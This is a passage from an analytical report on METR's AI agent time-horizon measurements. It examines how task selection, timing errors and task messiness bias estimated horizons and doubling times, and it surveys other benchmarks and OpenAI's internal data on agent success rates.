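If suite tasks differ from daily work in a way that shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the difference delays a forecast by a fixed time. Kwa and colleagues calculated that agents would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days. Halving all horizons would add 0.6 years to that forecast, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

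Even the largest gaps described above would be modest delays if they were constant. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026, a factor of 18 corresponds to 15 months of progress and a factor of six to about nine months. It is harder to tell which gaps are constant.

Contractors new to a project take longer than its maintainers, but probably not by a constant factor. If the extra time is mainly a fixed amount spent learning the project, it is proportionally large on short tasks and small on long ones. Suppose this learning takes 80 minutes, and an agent's time horizon rises from 100 to 200 minutes in contractor time. In maintainer time, the horizon rises sixfold, from 20 to 120 minutes. The trend would therefore look steeper in maintainer time until horizons became much longer than the learning time.

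Data from SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. Using annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would take, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, whereas o1's was slightly longer. They suggest that the annotators underestimated the easiest issues relative to contractors' times, which is what a fixed time overhead would produce.

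Witkin expects the opposite, arguing in Transformer that short tasks can't get much shorter but that specialists might finish the long ones far more quickly than METR's contractors did. Correcting the times would then narrow the range of task times and lengthen the doubling time. The few paired measurements from SWE-bench are evidence against his view, but they concern familiarity with a project, while he is mainly talking about expertise in a field. Nobody has timed specialists on METR's longest tasks to settle the question.

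Kwa responds in METR's January note that the suite's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much. This argument holds fairly well for the long-run trend. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks tenfold relative to the shortest, the true range would be a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings instead of 13.3. The doubling time since 2019 would then rise from 207 to about 276 days.

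It works less well over short periods. Between GPT-4o and o3, the horizon rose from 9 to 110 minutes, or 3.6 doublings. If the longer horizon were overstated threefold relative to the shorter one, only two doublings would remain. Kwa also reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the longer tasks are estimates.

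The evidence that messiness acts as a constant factor is encouraging but narrow, since no task scored above 8 for messiness. For merge decisions, METR found that the adjusted score rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This could mean that agents are improving faster at passing tests than at writing code people want. But the difference was only weakly significant, shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only the best models available at release, and reversed for scikit-learn.

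Such a gap could plausibly grow because training on tasks that a program can score rewards passing tests more directly than writing clear documentation. METR expects the gap to be less of a barrier if language models can judge qualities like clear documentation well enough to provide the same kind of training signal.

Context might become less of a problem for agents. New employees often need about a month to become useful, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a project the way a new hire does. Progress on work that needs context could then speed up.

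Collaboration is more likely to make the trend on METR's tasks diverge from the trend on real work. An engineer can often fix a small bug alone, but Kwa points out in METR's January note that most months-long tasks require working with others. Self-contained tasks like METR's therefore become less typical of real work as they get longer. An agent with a month-long horizon on such tasks might not be able to handle a month-long project in which colleagues keep changing the requirements.

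## How choosing hard tasks can distort the link between length and success

A gap between benchmark tasks and real work distorts a forecast most when the size of the gap changes with task length. Benchmark makers can create such a gap just by preferring tasks that current models fail, even if every task is realistic and every human completion time is accurate.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

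The formula behind the length–success curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. They are not, as METR's results for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks showed. An extra term can represent the difference:

logit p = β (log₂ h − log₂ t) + u

Here u is how much easier a task is for AI than its length suggests, in log-odds, so a negative u means the task is harder. At a slope of 0.6, a task with u = −0.6 is as hard for the agent as a typical task twice as long. If β and h describe the target population, u averages zero at every length in that population. In a suite, it averages zero only if the choice among tasks of the same length is unrelated to how hard they are for AI.

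Nguyen and Fithian use a similar term in one of their statistical models. Each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on how long it takes humans, which task family it belongs to, and a random amount specific to that task. They estimate these difficulties from the results of 26 AI systems.

Variation in u flattens the curve even when u averages zero. Suppose β is 1, and at every length half of the tasks have u = 2 and half have u = −2. On tasks as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds on 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. On tasks half as long, it succeeds on 95% and 27%, or 61% overall. Halving the length raises the log-odds of success by 1 within each group, but by only 0.45 overall.

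This makes shallow curves hard to interpret. Several analysts have taken them as evidence that an agent's risk of failing declines as it gets further into a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), any curve of this type with a natural-log slope of 1 or less could also come from a mixture of tasks whose risks are each constant but differ from task to task. METR's average slope, about 0.87 in that form, is in this range. Running each task repeatedly helps, but the paper concludes that finding out how the risk changes within a task requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

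An even spread like the one above does not change the 50% horizon. Selecting for hard tasks is worse because it also raises the average difficulty.

### How a filter flattens the curve

Suppose a benchmark maker keeps only the tasks that an earlier model failed. The average u of the remaining tasks is negative, and it is most negative among short tasks. The earlier model passes most short tasks, so the few that remain are unusually hard for their length. It fails nearly all long tasks, so the filter removes few of them and barely changes their average u.

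In an invented example, tasks are either AI-easy or AI-hard, and a new agent succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, whatever their length. At one hour, 80% of tasks are easy. At eight hours, only 30% are. The agent's true success rates are therefore:

- 1 hour: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%
- 8 hours: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5%

The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −0.30 over three doublings of task length, or 0.56 per doubling. They reach zero at about 5.5 hours, the agent's true horizon.

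The benchmark maker now runs an older model once on every task and discards the tasks the model passes. Among one-hour tasks, the older model fails 10% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Among eight-hour tasks, it fails 60% of the easy ones and 95% of the hard ones.

| | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks per 100, before the filter | 80 | 30 |
| Hard tasks per 100, before the filter | 20 | 70 |
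| Easy tasks left | 8 | 18 |
| Hard tasks left | 16 | 66.5 |
| New agent's success before the filter | 80% | 42.5% |
| New agent's success after the filter | 45% | 36% |

The filter removes 76 of every 100 one-hour tasks but only about 15 of every 100 eight-hour tasks. The new agent's success rate drops by 35 percentage points on one-hour tasks and by less than 7 on eight-hour tasks. The slope falls to 0.125, and the fitted line crosses 50% at about 20 minutes, so the same agent's 50% horizon is a seventeenth of what it was. Its 80% horizon drops from one hour to about half a second.

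These numbers are absurd partly because both horizons now lie outside the range of the tasks, all of which take at least an hour. The slope is also well below 0.25, METR's cutoff for a meaningful horizon, so a careful evaluator would distrust the result. A weaker filter would distort the estimates less, but the distortion would be harder to notice.

METR has not described using a filter like this. It does prefer tasks beyond current models, but whether that causes bias depends on how it finds them. Writing longer tasks does not cause bias, because the curve already accounts for length. The average u becomes negative only if the writers tend to pick tasks that are harder for AI than other possible tasks of the same length.

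### The effect on horizons and on growth

Suppose that the average u in a suite follows a straight line, b₀ + b₁ log₂ t, with t and h in hours. Then b₀ is the bias on one-hour tasks and b₁ is how much the bias changes with each doubling of length. (In the example, b₀ is −1.59 and b₁ is +0.44.) Putting this in place of u gives

logit p = (β log₂ h + b₀) − (β − b₁) log₂ t

The measured horizon, t*, is the length at which the right-hand side is zero:

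log₂ t* = (β log₂ h + b₀) / (β − b₁)

If b₁ is zero, this simplifies to log₂ t* = log₂ h + b₀/β, so the bias multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. With β = 0.6 and b₀ = −0.6, every horizon is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still right. METR's defence of its long-run trend relies on this case.

Errors in human times enter the formula in the same way as u, because a task with an overstated time looks easy for its length. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time. A bias in b₀ alone would have the same effect.

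A bias in b₁ does change the trend. When a model's true horizon doubles, log₂ h rises by 1 and log₂ t* rises by β/(β − b₁). At a true slope of 0.6 and a true doubling time of four months, the results are:

| b₁ | Measured slope | Measured doublings per true doubling | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5.3 months |
| −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 4.7 months |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 months |
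| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 months |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 months |

Filtering for hard tasks makes b₁ positive, so it can make models look weaker and progress look faster at the same time. On a flattened curve, a small improvement in success moves the 50% point a long way. Suppose a better agent in the worked example succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Its true horizon is about 19 hours, 3.4 times the previous agent's. On the filtered tasks, its horizon is about 260 hours, nearly 800 times the previous agent's horizon on the same tasks.

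The formula assumes that every model attempts the same fixed suite and that the bias is the same for all of them. It is only approximate unless the remaining spread in u is symmetric. It also requires b₁ to be smaller than β. If the two were equal, success would not depend on length and there would be no horizon. If b₁ were larger, agents would do better on longer tasks.

The straight line is the least realistic assumption. In the worked example, it implies that the bias disappears at about 12 hours and that tasks longer than that are easier in the filtered suite than in the full set. But discarding the tasks an older model passed is unlikely to leave easier ones. A real bias would shrink towards zero on very long tasks, so measured horizons would eventually catch up with the true ones and the extra growth would stop.

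The fitted curve can still overshoot because it must be linear in log-odds, even if the bias isn't. METR found this effect in real data when it checked Claude Opus 4.6, whose failures on very short tasks raised its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship between length and difficulty found so far to hold for newly written longer tasks, and they warn that checks on a linear model would not detect a change.

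Nobody can work out b₀ or b₁ from a suite's own results. A measured slope of 0.5 could mean the true slope is 0.5 and the suite is unbiased, or the true slope is 0.6 and b₁ is 0.1. Nguyen and Fithian's task difficulties don't help, because each is measured relative to the rest of the suite. An evaluator would need results on tasks drawn from the target population to estimate b₀ and b₁.

### Biases in other directions

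A suite can also combine trivially easy short tasks with deliberately hard long ones. METR wrote its shortest questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and its later, longer tasks for stronger models. If this made u positive for short tasks and negative for long ones, b₁ would be negative and the measured rate of progress would be too low.

Suppose that the average u falls steadily from +0.9 at one minute to −0.9 at 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours), and that the true slope is 0.6. A model with a true horizon of one minute would get a measured horizon of 2.2 minutes, and one with a true horizon of 17 hours would get 7.7 hours, so ten true doublings would be measured as 7.7 doublings. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the questions under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks. The jump fits this pattern, although the two sets differ in many other ways.

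Screening for clean, self-contained tasks excludes other work, much of which is probably harder for AI. This makes the average u positive and horizons too long. The trend stays correct if the screen removes the same share of AI-hard work at every length. But long projects are more likely to involve colleagues, unclear goals and unwritten knowledge, so the screen may remove a larger share of them.

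Suppose messy tasks have log-odds of success 1.5 lower than clean tasks of the same length, and their share of real tasks rises evenly with each doubling of length, from 20% at one hour to 80% at 64 hours. The suite contains only clean tasks, and log-odds on it fall by 0.6 with each doubling of length. If we average the log-odds of real tasks at each length, an agent with a one-hour horizon on the suite has a horizon of about 45 minutes on real work, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon on the suite has a horizon of about 21 hours. Six doublings of the horizon on the suite therefore correspond to only 4.8 on real work.

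Timing errors could push the trend either way. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too hard for their recorded length. METR's March note gives a reason to expect the opposite. When measurements are noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times were overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for noise could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

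| Choice or error | Sign of b₁ | Measured horizons | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping tasks that an older model failed | Positive | Too short | Too fast |
| Easy short tasks beside hard long ones | Negative | Too long for weak models, too short for strong ones | Too slow |
| Removing messy work equally at all lengths | Zero | Too long | Correct |
| Removing more messy work at long lengths | Positive | Too long, increasingly so for strong models | Too fast |
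| Stronger people timed on harder tasks | Negative | Too short for strong models | Too slow |
| Overstated times for the longest tasks | Positive | Too long for strong models | Too fast |

A preference for hard tasks and a preference for clean ones have opposite effects on the level of the horizon, so they partly cancel out. But their effects on the trend can add up, so a suite with both biases could give a roughly correct horizon for today's best model and still exaggerate how fast horizons are growing. In that case, the trend would be less reliable than the individual horizons, which is the opposite of the usual advice about METR's results. Whether this applies to METR's suite depends on how these two biases compare with the ones that make b₁ negative, which nobody has measured.

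### Refreshing a suite against each new model

When models pass most of a suite, its makers have to add harder tasks. Suppose that they build each new suite against the best model available. For tasks as long as that model's true horizon, the average u is −0.6, and it rises by 0.2 with each doubling of length. The true slope is 0.6. Four successive models, each with twice the true horizon of the one before, would get these results:

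| Model | True horizon | Suite built against A | Suite built against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 1.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| B | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| C | 16 hours | 11 hours | 5.7 hours |
| D | 32 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |

Within each suite, every true doubling of the horizon looks like one and a half doublings. The refresh halves model C's measured horizon, although the model is the same. If the makers keep the old results for A, B and C and test only D on the new suite, the measured horizon rises only from 11 hours for C to 16 for D, so progress appears to slow suddenly. Running every model on the new suite removes this apparent slowdown, but the measured growth rate is still too high throughout. When A and C are each tested on the suite built against that model, their measured horizons differ by a factor of four, as their true horizons do, because both models are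 at the same point in the cycle.

Selection usually lowers the score of the model that the makers tested against more than it lowers other models' scores, although the table assumes that it affects all models equally. Some of that model's failures were bad luck. If every attempt in the worked example were independent, the older model would pass 43% of the surviving one-hour tasks on a second try, after failing all of them on the first. A new model with the same abilities would also pass 43%, so it would seem much more capable than the older model, which scored zero when the tasks were selected.

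Luck probably matters less for real agents, because their results are more consistent across attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of pairings of an AI system with a task, the system passed every attempt or failed every attempt. The share would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and the fitted curves correct.

The other reason is that each model has its own weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the old one or by making different ones, since the test lacks the examples that would reveal its new errors. The filter also removes tasks that test skills the old model had mastered, so the refreshed suite would not detect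 whether a newer agent was worse at one of those skills.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly this affects the model used as the filter. They used 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests of reading and common sense. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and dropped the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then ran all 18 models on the remaining questions.

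Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all models' scores. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. When the model being tested had also been used for the filtering, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models was also unstable, partly because their scores were now close together.

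The same thing happens when people write the hard examples. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. Annotators tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. In the last two of the three rounds, that model was RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that the large version of RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on those two rounds. Most other models scored near chance, and only the largest models from a newer family did better.

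These models were much smaller than today's agents and answered short questions, so the experiments show that the effect exists but not how large it would be in a horizon suite. METR's task writers also work from a general sense of what models can't do, so their tasks should depend less on one model's mistakes. METR notes that different models' results on its suite are correlated, which means much of what makes a task hard is common to all the models.

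Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter, the more it favoured questions whose correct answers human annotators had disagreed about, a side effect that no new model will fix. In an agent suite, the equivalent would be tasks with ambiguous instructions or faulty scoring programs, all of which a filter for hard tasks keeps because every model fails them.

METR's change to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much a refresh can tilt the trend. METR changed its testing software at the same time, which by itself moved GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. But METR also ran three models on both suites with the old software:

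| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 116 min |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 grew from about 3.4 doublings to 4.3 on the new suite. If the measured slope was 0.6 to begin with, an increase of 0.13 in b₁ would produce this change. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three models with wide error bars, and it doesn't show which suite is closer to real work. If a change in b₁ explains the wider gap, the fitted slopes should be about a fifth lower on the new suite.

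Changes of this size matter for claims that progress is accelerating. After the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, the doubling time dropped from 131 to about 110 days. Faster progress could have produced this drop, but so could a further increase of 0.1 in b₁, without any change in the true rate of progress.

Benchmark makers who need hard tasks could avoid much of the problem by recording each task's chance of surviving the filter and weighting each surviving task by one divided by that chance. In the worked example, each easy one-hour task would count as 10 tasks and each hard one as 1.25, which brings the new agent's success rate back to 80%. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, since the 24 surviving one-hour tasks would give only about as much precision as 12 unfiltered ones. It also fails for any kind of task that the filter always removes, so the makers would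 have to keep a few randomly chosen tasks that the older model passed.

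## What the task data show about length and difficulty

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reported that among METR's tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Selecting for hard tasks could have caused this by flattening the curve relating task length to AI success, but there are other possible causes.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They took the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1 and fitted

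logit p = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, β is a slope that all the systems share, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, that could bend but never decrease. METR had already tried giving each model its own spline, without much success. A single curve shared by all the systems can be fitted to far more data than a separate curve for each.

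A second version adds each task's hidden difficulty, described earlier. It relies on item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is from one set of answers.

To test the curves, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve on four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Both curves did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide with the straight line, so the flat stretch barely affects their horizons.

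Models needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the revised horizons for the GPT-4 generation fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability without converting it into minutes or hours. After rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on METR's suite. Converting that ability into human time is less certain, and selection by difficulty would distort this step most directly.

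The data end in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos, so the curve does not cover the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November.

### What could have flattened the curve

Selection for difficulty would explain the location of the flat stretch fairly well. The leading models of 2023 and most of 2024 had horizons in this range, and METR was presumably writing many of the HCAST tasks then. Anyone who wanted tasks that those models failed would have skipped most ordinary five-minute tasks and kept the occasional hard one, but many ordinary 30-minute tasks would already have been hard enough.

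But the selection would have to be strong. At a slope of 0.6, the log-odds of success should fall by 2.3 between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. To cancel out that drop, if the 30-minute tasks are typical for their length, an agent with a 50% chance on ordinary two-minute tasks would need to have only a 9% chance on the suite's two-minute tasks. METR has not described any filter that could do this. A flat stretch with any cause would mostly affect systems whose horizons lie inside it, so the fact that the straight line fits GPT-4-era systems worst does not point to selection in particular.

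The flat stretch may also come from the change from SWAA to HCAST tasks. SWAA questions take people at most 30 seconds and need only an answer, while even a small HCAST task requires the agent to look through files, run commands and submit the result in the right form. If these steps set a minimum difficulty, a two-minute HCAST task could be about as hard for a weak agent as a ten-minute one. The minimum would matter less as tasks got longer, so it explains the start of the flat stretch better than its continuation to 30 minutes. METR found in March that leaving out the SWAA questions changed its horizon estimates by less than 10%.

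Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve, because they mix up short and long tasks. METR's March analysis implies that a single timed attempt is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and the average of three attempts by about 1.6. Even if every task recorded at 2 to 30 minutes truly fell in that range, errors of a factor of 1.6 would flatten the curve there by only about a third. An expert's estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.9, which could completely hide the relationship over such a narrow range, but most of the suite's times are measured rather than estimated. The recorded times of short tasks also include a large and varying share spent on the test procedure, so two ten-minute tasks could contain 2.5 and 7.5 minutes of actual work.

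The minimum difficulty and the timing errors together could plausibly account for much of the flat stretch, and the timing errors at least are well documented. Selection is therefore not needed as an explanation, but it can't be ruled out, because all three would produce the same pattern in these data. Since the spline cannot fall, it would also be flat over a range where longer tasks were slightly easier.

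### How much length leaves unexplained

METR's original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), says that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. It suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. The claim holds across the whole suite, but human time explains much less of the difference in success among tasks of similar length.

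The clearest example is GPT-5, which, as noted earlier, always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and never solved another third. At a slope of 0.6, length alone predicts success rates ranging from 59% for the shortest of these tasks to 44% for the longest. If each run had been a coin flip, GPT-5 would have had the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of the tasks, but it did so on about two thirds.

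If difficulty among tasks of the same length follows a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 doublings of human time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is then as hard for GPT-5 as an average task more than six times as long.

Timing error can't explain much of this variation. Errors of the size METR estimates would account for about 6% of the variance if three people had been timed on every task, and about 31% if every time were an expert's estimate. Most of the variation must come from the tasks themselves and from GPT-5's particular strengths and weaknesses.

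How large 2.7 doublings is depends on the range of task lengths. The range from one second to 30 hours covers nearly 17 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly over it on a log scale, length would explain about three quarters of the variation in difficulty. With a similarly even spread between 30 minutes and eight hours, which is only four doublings, length would explain about 15%. The choice of tasks therefore matters most when an evaluator focuses on lengths near one model's horizon.

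METR often has few tasks about as long as the best models' time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data METR was using in 2025, when the best models had horizons in that range. If tasks vary as much as the ones GPT-5 faced, the success rate on 14 of them could easily be off by 22 percentage points in either direction, depending on which tasks happened to be written. Adding long tasks has reduced the uncertainty. METR reports that with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more of them, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

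Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that variation in difficulty among tasks of similar length makes METR's 80% horizons roughly ten times too long. Moss reasons that the horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, while hard tasks lower an agent's reliability more than easy ones raise it. Hard tasks do have this larger effect, but it is doubtful that the horizons describe a task of typical difficulty. METR's regression pools easy and hard tasks, so the variation already makes the fitted curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. When METR tried about ten other curves on Claude Opus 4.6, including a simple rolling average of success rates, the 80% horizons differed by only about a factor of two. Moss adds that the correction would move forecasts by no more than about a year, since it shifts all the models together.

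### Length and success in other domains

METR's suite could be unusual, so in July 2025 METR looked for the same pattern in nine existing benchmarks, relying mainly on published scores. Where a benchmark gave results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. For multiple-choice tests, it added a term for lucky guesses.

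The assumed slope can greatly change the estimated horizon. An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 47 hours if the slope is 0.25, about 5 hours if it is 0.6, and 2.2 hours if it is 1.2. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope well above 0.6, METR found that assuming 0.6 gave OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

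The relationship between length and success varied widely:

| Benchmark | Measure of length | Link with success |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | Human time | Strong |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Human time | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME | Length of video | Weak |
| LongVideoBench | Length of video | GPT-4o drops only 10% from the shortest to the longest |
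| LVBench | Length of video | Almost none |
| CG-Bench | Length of the relevant clips | None, or very weak |

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The slope of success against video length was roughly 0.14, well below METR's cutoff of 0.25. To test whether long videos were just full of irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the clips needed for each answer. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of clip length, and the margin of error included zero.

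These video results are weaker evidence against time horizons than they look. Someone with a video player can skip to the right moment, so the length of the video is a poor guide to how long the question takes a person. METR also suspects that a question about an hour of footage needs no more steps than a question about a minute of footage. The price of freelance coding jobs didn't predict success either, but price is also only a proxy for the time a job takes a person.

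GPQA Diamond is more troubling because it does measure length by human time. Length was linked to difficulty for a weak model, but the link faded as scores approached the maximum. This could be chance, since the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of lengths. The link would also fade if the last unsolved questions were hard for reasons unrelated to length, such as a wrong answer key. METR listed answer-key errors as a possible cause but had not checked for them.

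Science questions, maths contests and programming all gave horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes at the time, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap too large for the assumed slope to explain. According to Epoch AI, a research group, people took a median of about 112 seconds on the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and the best agent of the time scored 42.5%. Treating all the tasks as 112 seconds long gives a horizon of about 80 seconds at a slope of 0.6 and about 50 seconds at 0.25. The makers of OSWorld traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so weakness in one skill that every task needed may explain much of the gap.

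METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, though the doubling time ranged from about three months on a mock maths contest to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Nathan Witkin, replying to a reader on Transformer, denied that this was independent support for METR's trend. He argued that many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. He is right that comparing benchmarks would not remove errors they all share. METR acknowledged much of this, saying that benchmarks are probably easier for models than real tasks and that people may tend to build them where progress is about to happen.

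A long time horizon on one kind of task does not show that a system can do other work of the same length. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that gives chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but even if it is right, computers of that period could not do a day's office work.

### Errors in the human times

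On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published the reanalysis of human times mentioned earlier. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, which equals a little over four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR treats each task's time as exact. The reanalysis instead carried through to its final results the uncertainty from failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and estimates for tasks that nobody completed. The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider.

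It makes sense that failed attempts have so little effect on the trend. Epoch AI notes that people succeeded on nearly all of METR's four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. One way to account for this is to divide the time by the success rate, as METR did for OSWorld. A one-hour task would count as two hours, while a four-second task would stay at four seconds. The range between them, originally almost ten doublings, would grow by one doubling, so the doubling time would fall by about 9%.

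METR's March note suggests that random timing errors affect some models more than others. Its correction for noise lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. A trend fitted to years of models changes little when the last few points move, but those points are most of the evidence on whether progress has sped up in the past few months.

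Some individual task times are clearly far off. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test the remaining possibility, that stronger people were timed on harder tasks. Even a moderate bias of this kind would matter. Suppose that the people timed on four-minute tasks were of average speed, that those timed on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast, and that the advantage grew steadily in between. The longest tasks would then take someone of average speed 32 hours. The tasks would span 8.9 doublings in length instead of 7.9, and a measured doubling time of 110 days would really be about 98, a larger change than any of the published variations produced.

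### The missing comparison

These checks make it unlikely that METR's trend depends on the very short questions, on one particular curve, or on treating the human times as exact. But none of the checks includes a task that the benchmark's makers decided not to build or keep.

Suppose METR had considered 1,000 five-minute tasks and built the 50 that looked hardest. METR would calculate its confidence intervals by resampling those 50. Nguyen and Fithian would use the results on some of them to predict the results on the rest, and the predictions could be excellent because METR had chosen both groups in the same way. ErnestScribbler would correct the human times for the same 50 tasks. All these results could agree and still be wrong about five-minute tasks in general, because they come from the same selected tasks. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions that determine whether a time horizon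 measures what people want it to measure. The first is whether the tasks are representative of real ones. They assume that the tasks are, and their diagnostics address only the last two questions.

Measuring the effect of selection would require running the same models on filtered and unfiltered tasks of equal length. An evaluator could draw tasks at random from a company's records, time people on all of them, and note which ones an older model fails. Newer models would then attempt the whole set. At each length, the difference between their success rates on the older model's failures and on the full set would show how much the filter changes the curve. Phang and colleagues did something similar with short language questions, but they didn't time people, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on length.

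The experiment would need more tasks than METR usually has at one length. With results as varied as GPT-5's, detecting a 20-point difference takes roughly 70 tasks in each group. Running each task more times would help little because an agent tends to get the same result each time. In the worked example of filtering, only about a quarter of one-hour tasks remained, so ending up with 70 would require a pool of nearly 300.

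Short tasks would be the quickest to test, and the flat stretch is another reason to start with them. If difficulty rose steadily between 2 and 30 minutes on the random tasks but stayed level on the older model's failures, selection would be a much better explanation for METR's curve than it is now. If difficulty stayed level on both, the cause would more likely be timing errors or a minimum difficulty that all agent tasks share. Timing three people on each of 300 fifteen-minute tasks would take 225 hours, slightly less than METR might need to time a single 40-hour task.

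## Success rates on work people actually give to agents

Benchmark makers choose the tasks in a horizon suite, whereas in delegated work people choose which of their own tasks to hand to an agent, usually to get the work done rather than to measure the agent. AI companies keep records of the work their own staff delegate to agents, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google published some of the results.

### Inside OpenAI's research teams

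OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on November 18, 2026. Both reports cover coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use in their daily work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

For the September report, an agent acting as an automated classifier judged whether other agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person and left out any whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, the classifier reached a verdict on 70% of tasks and 46% of those succeeded, the success rate on all the tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The excluded tasks are probably not a random selection, since it is easier to tell that a program crashed than that a research plan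 is mediocre.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often needed help. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, someone had intervened at least once. The November figures count only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them for two length bands:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
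|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
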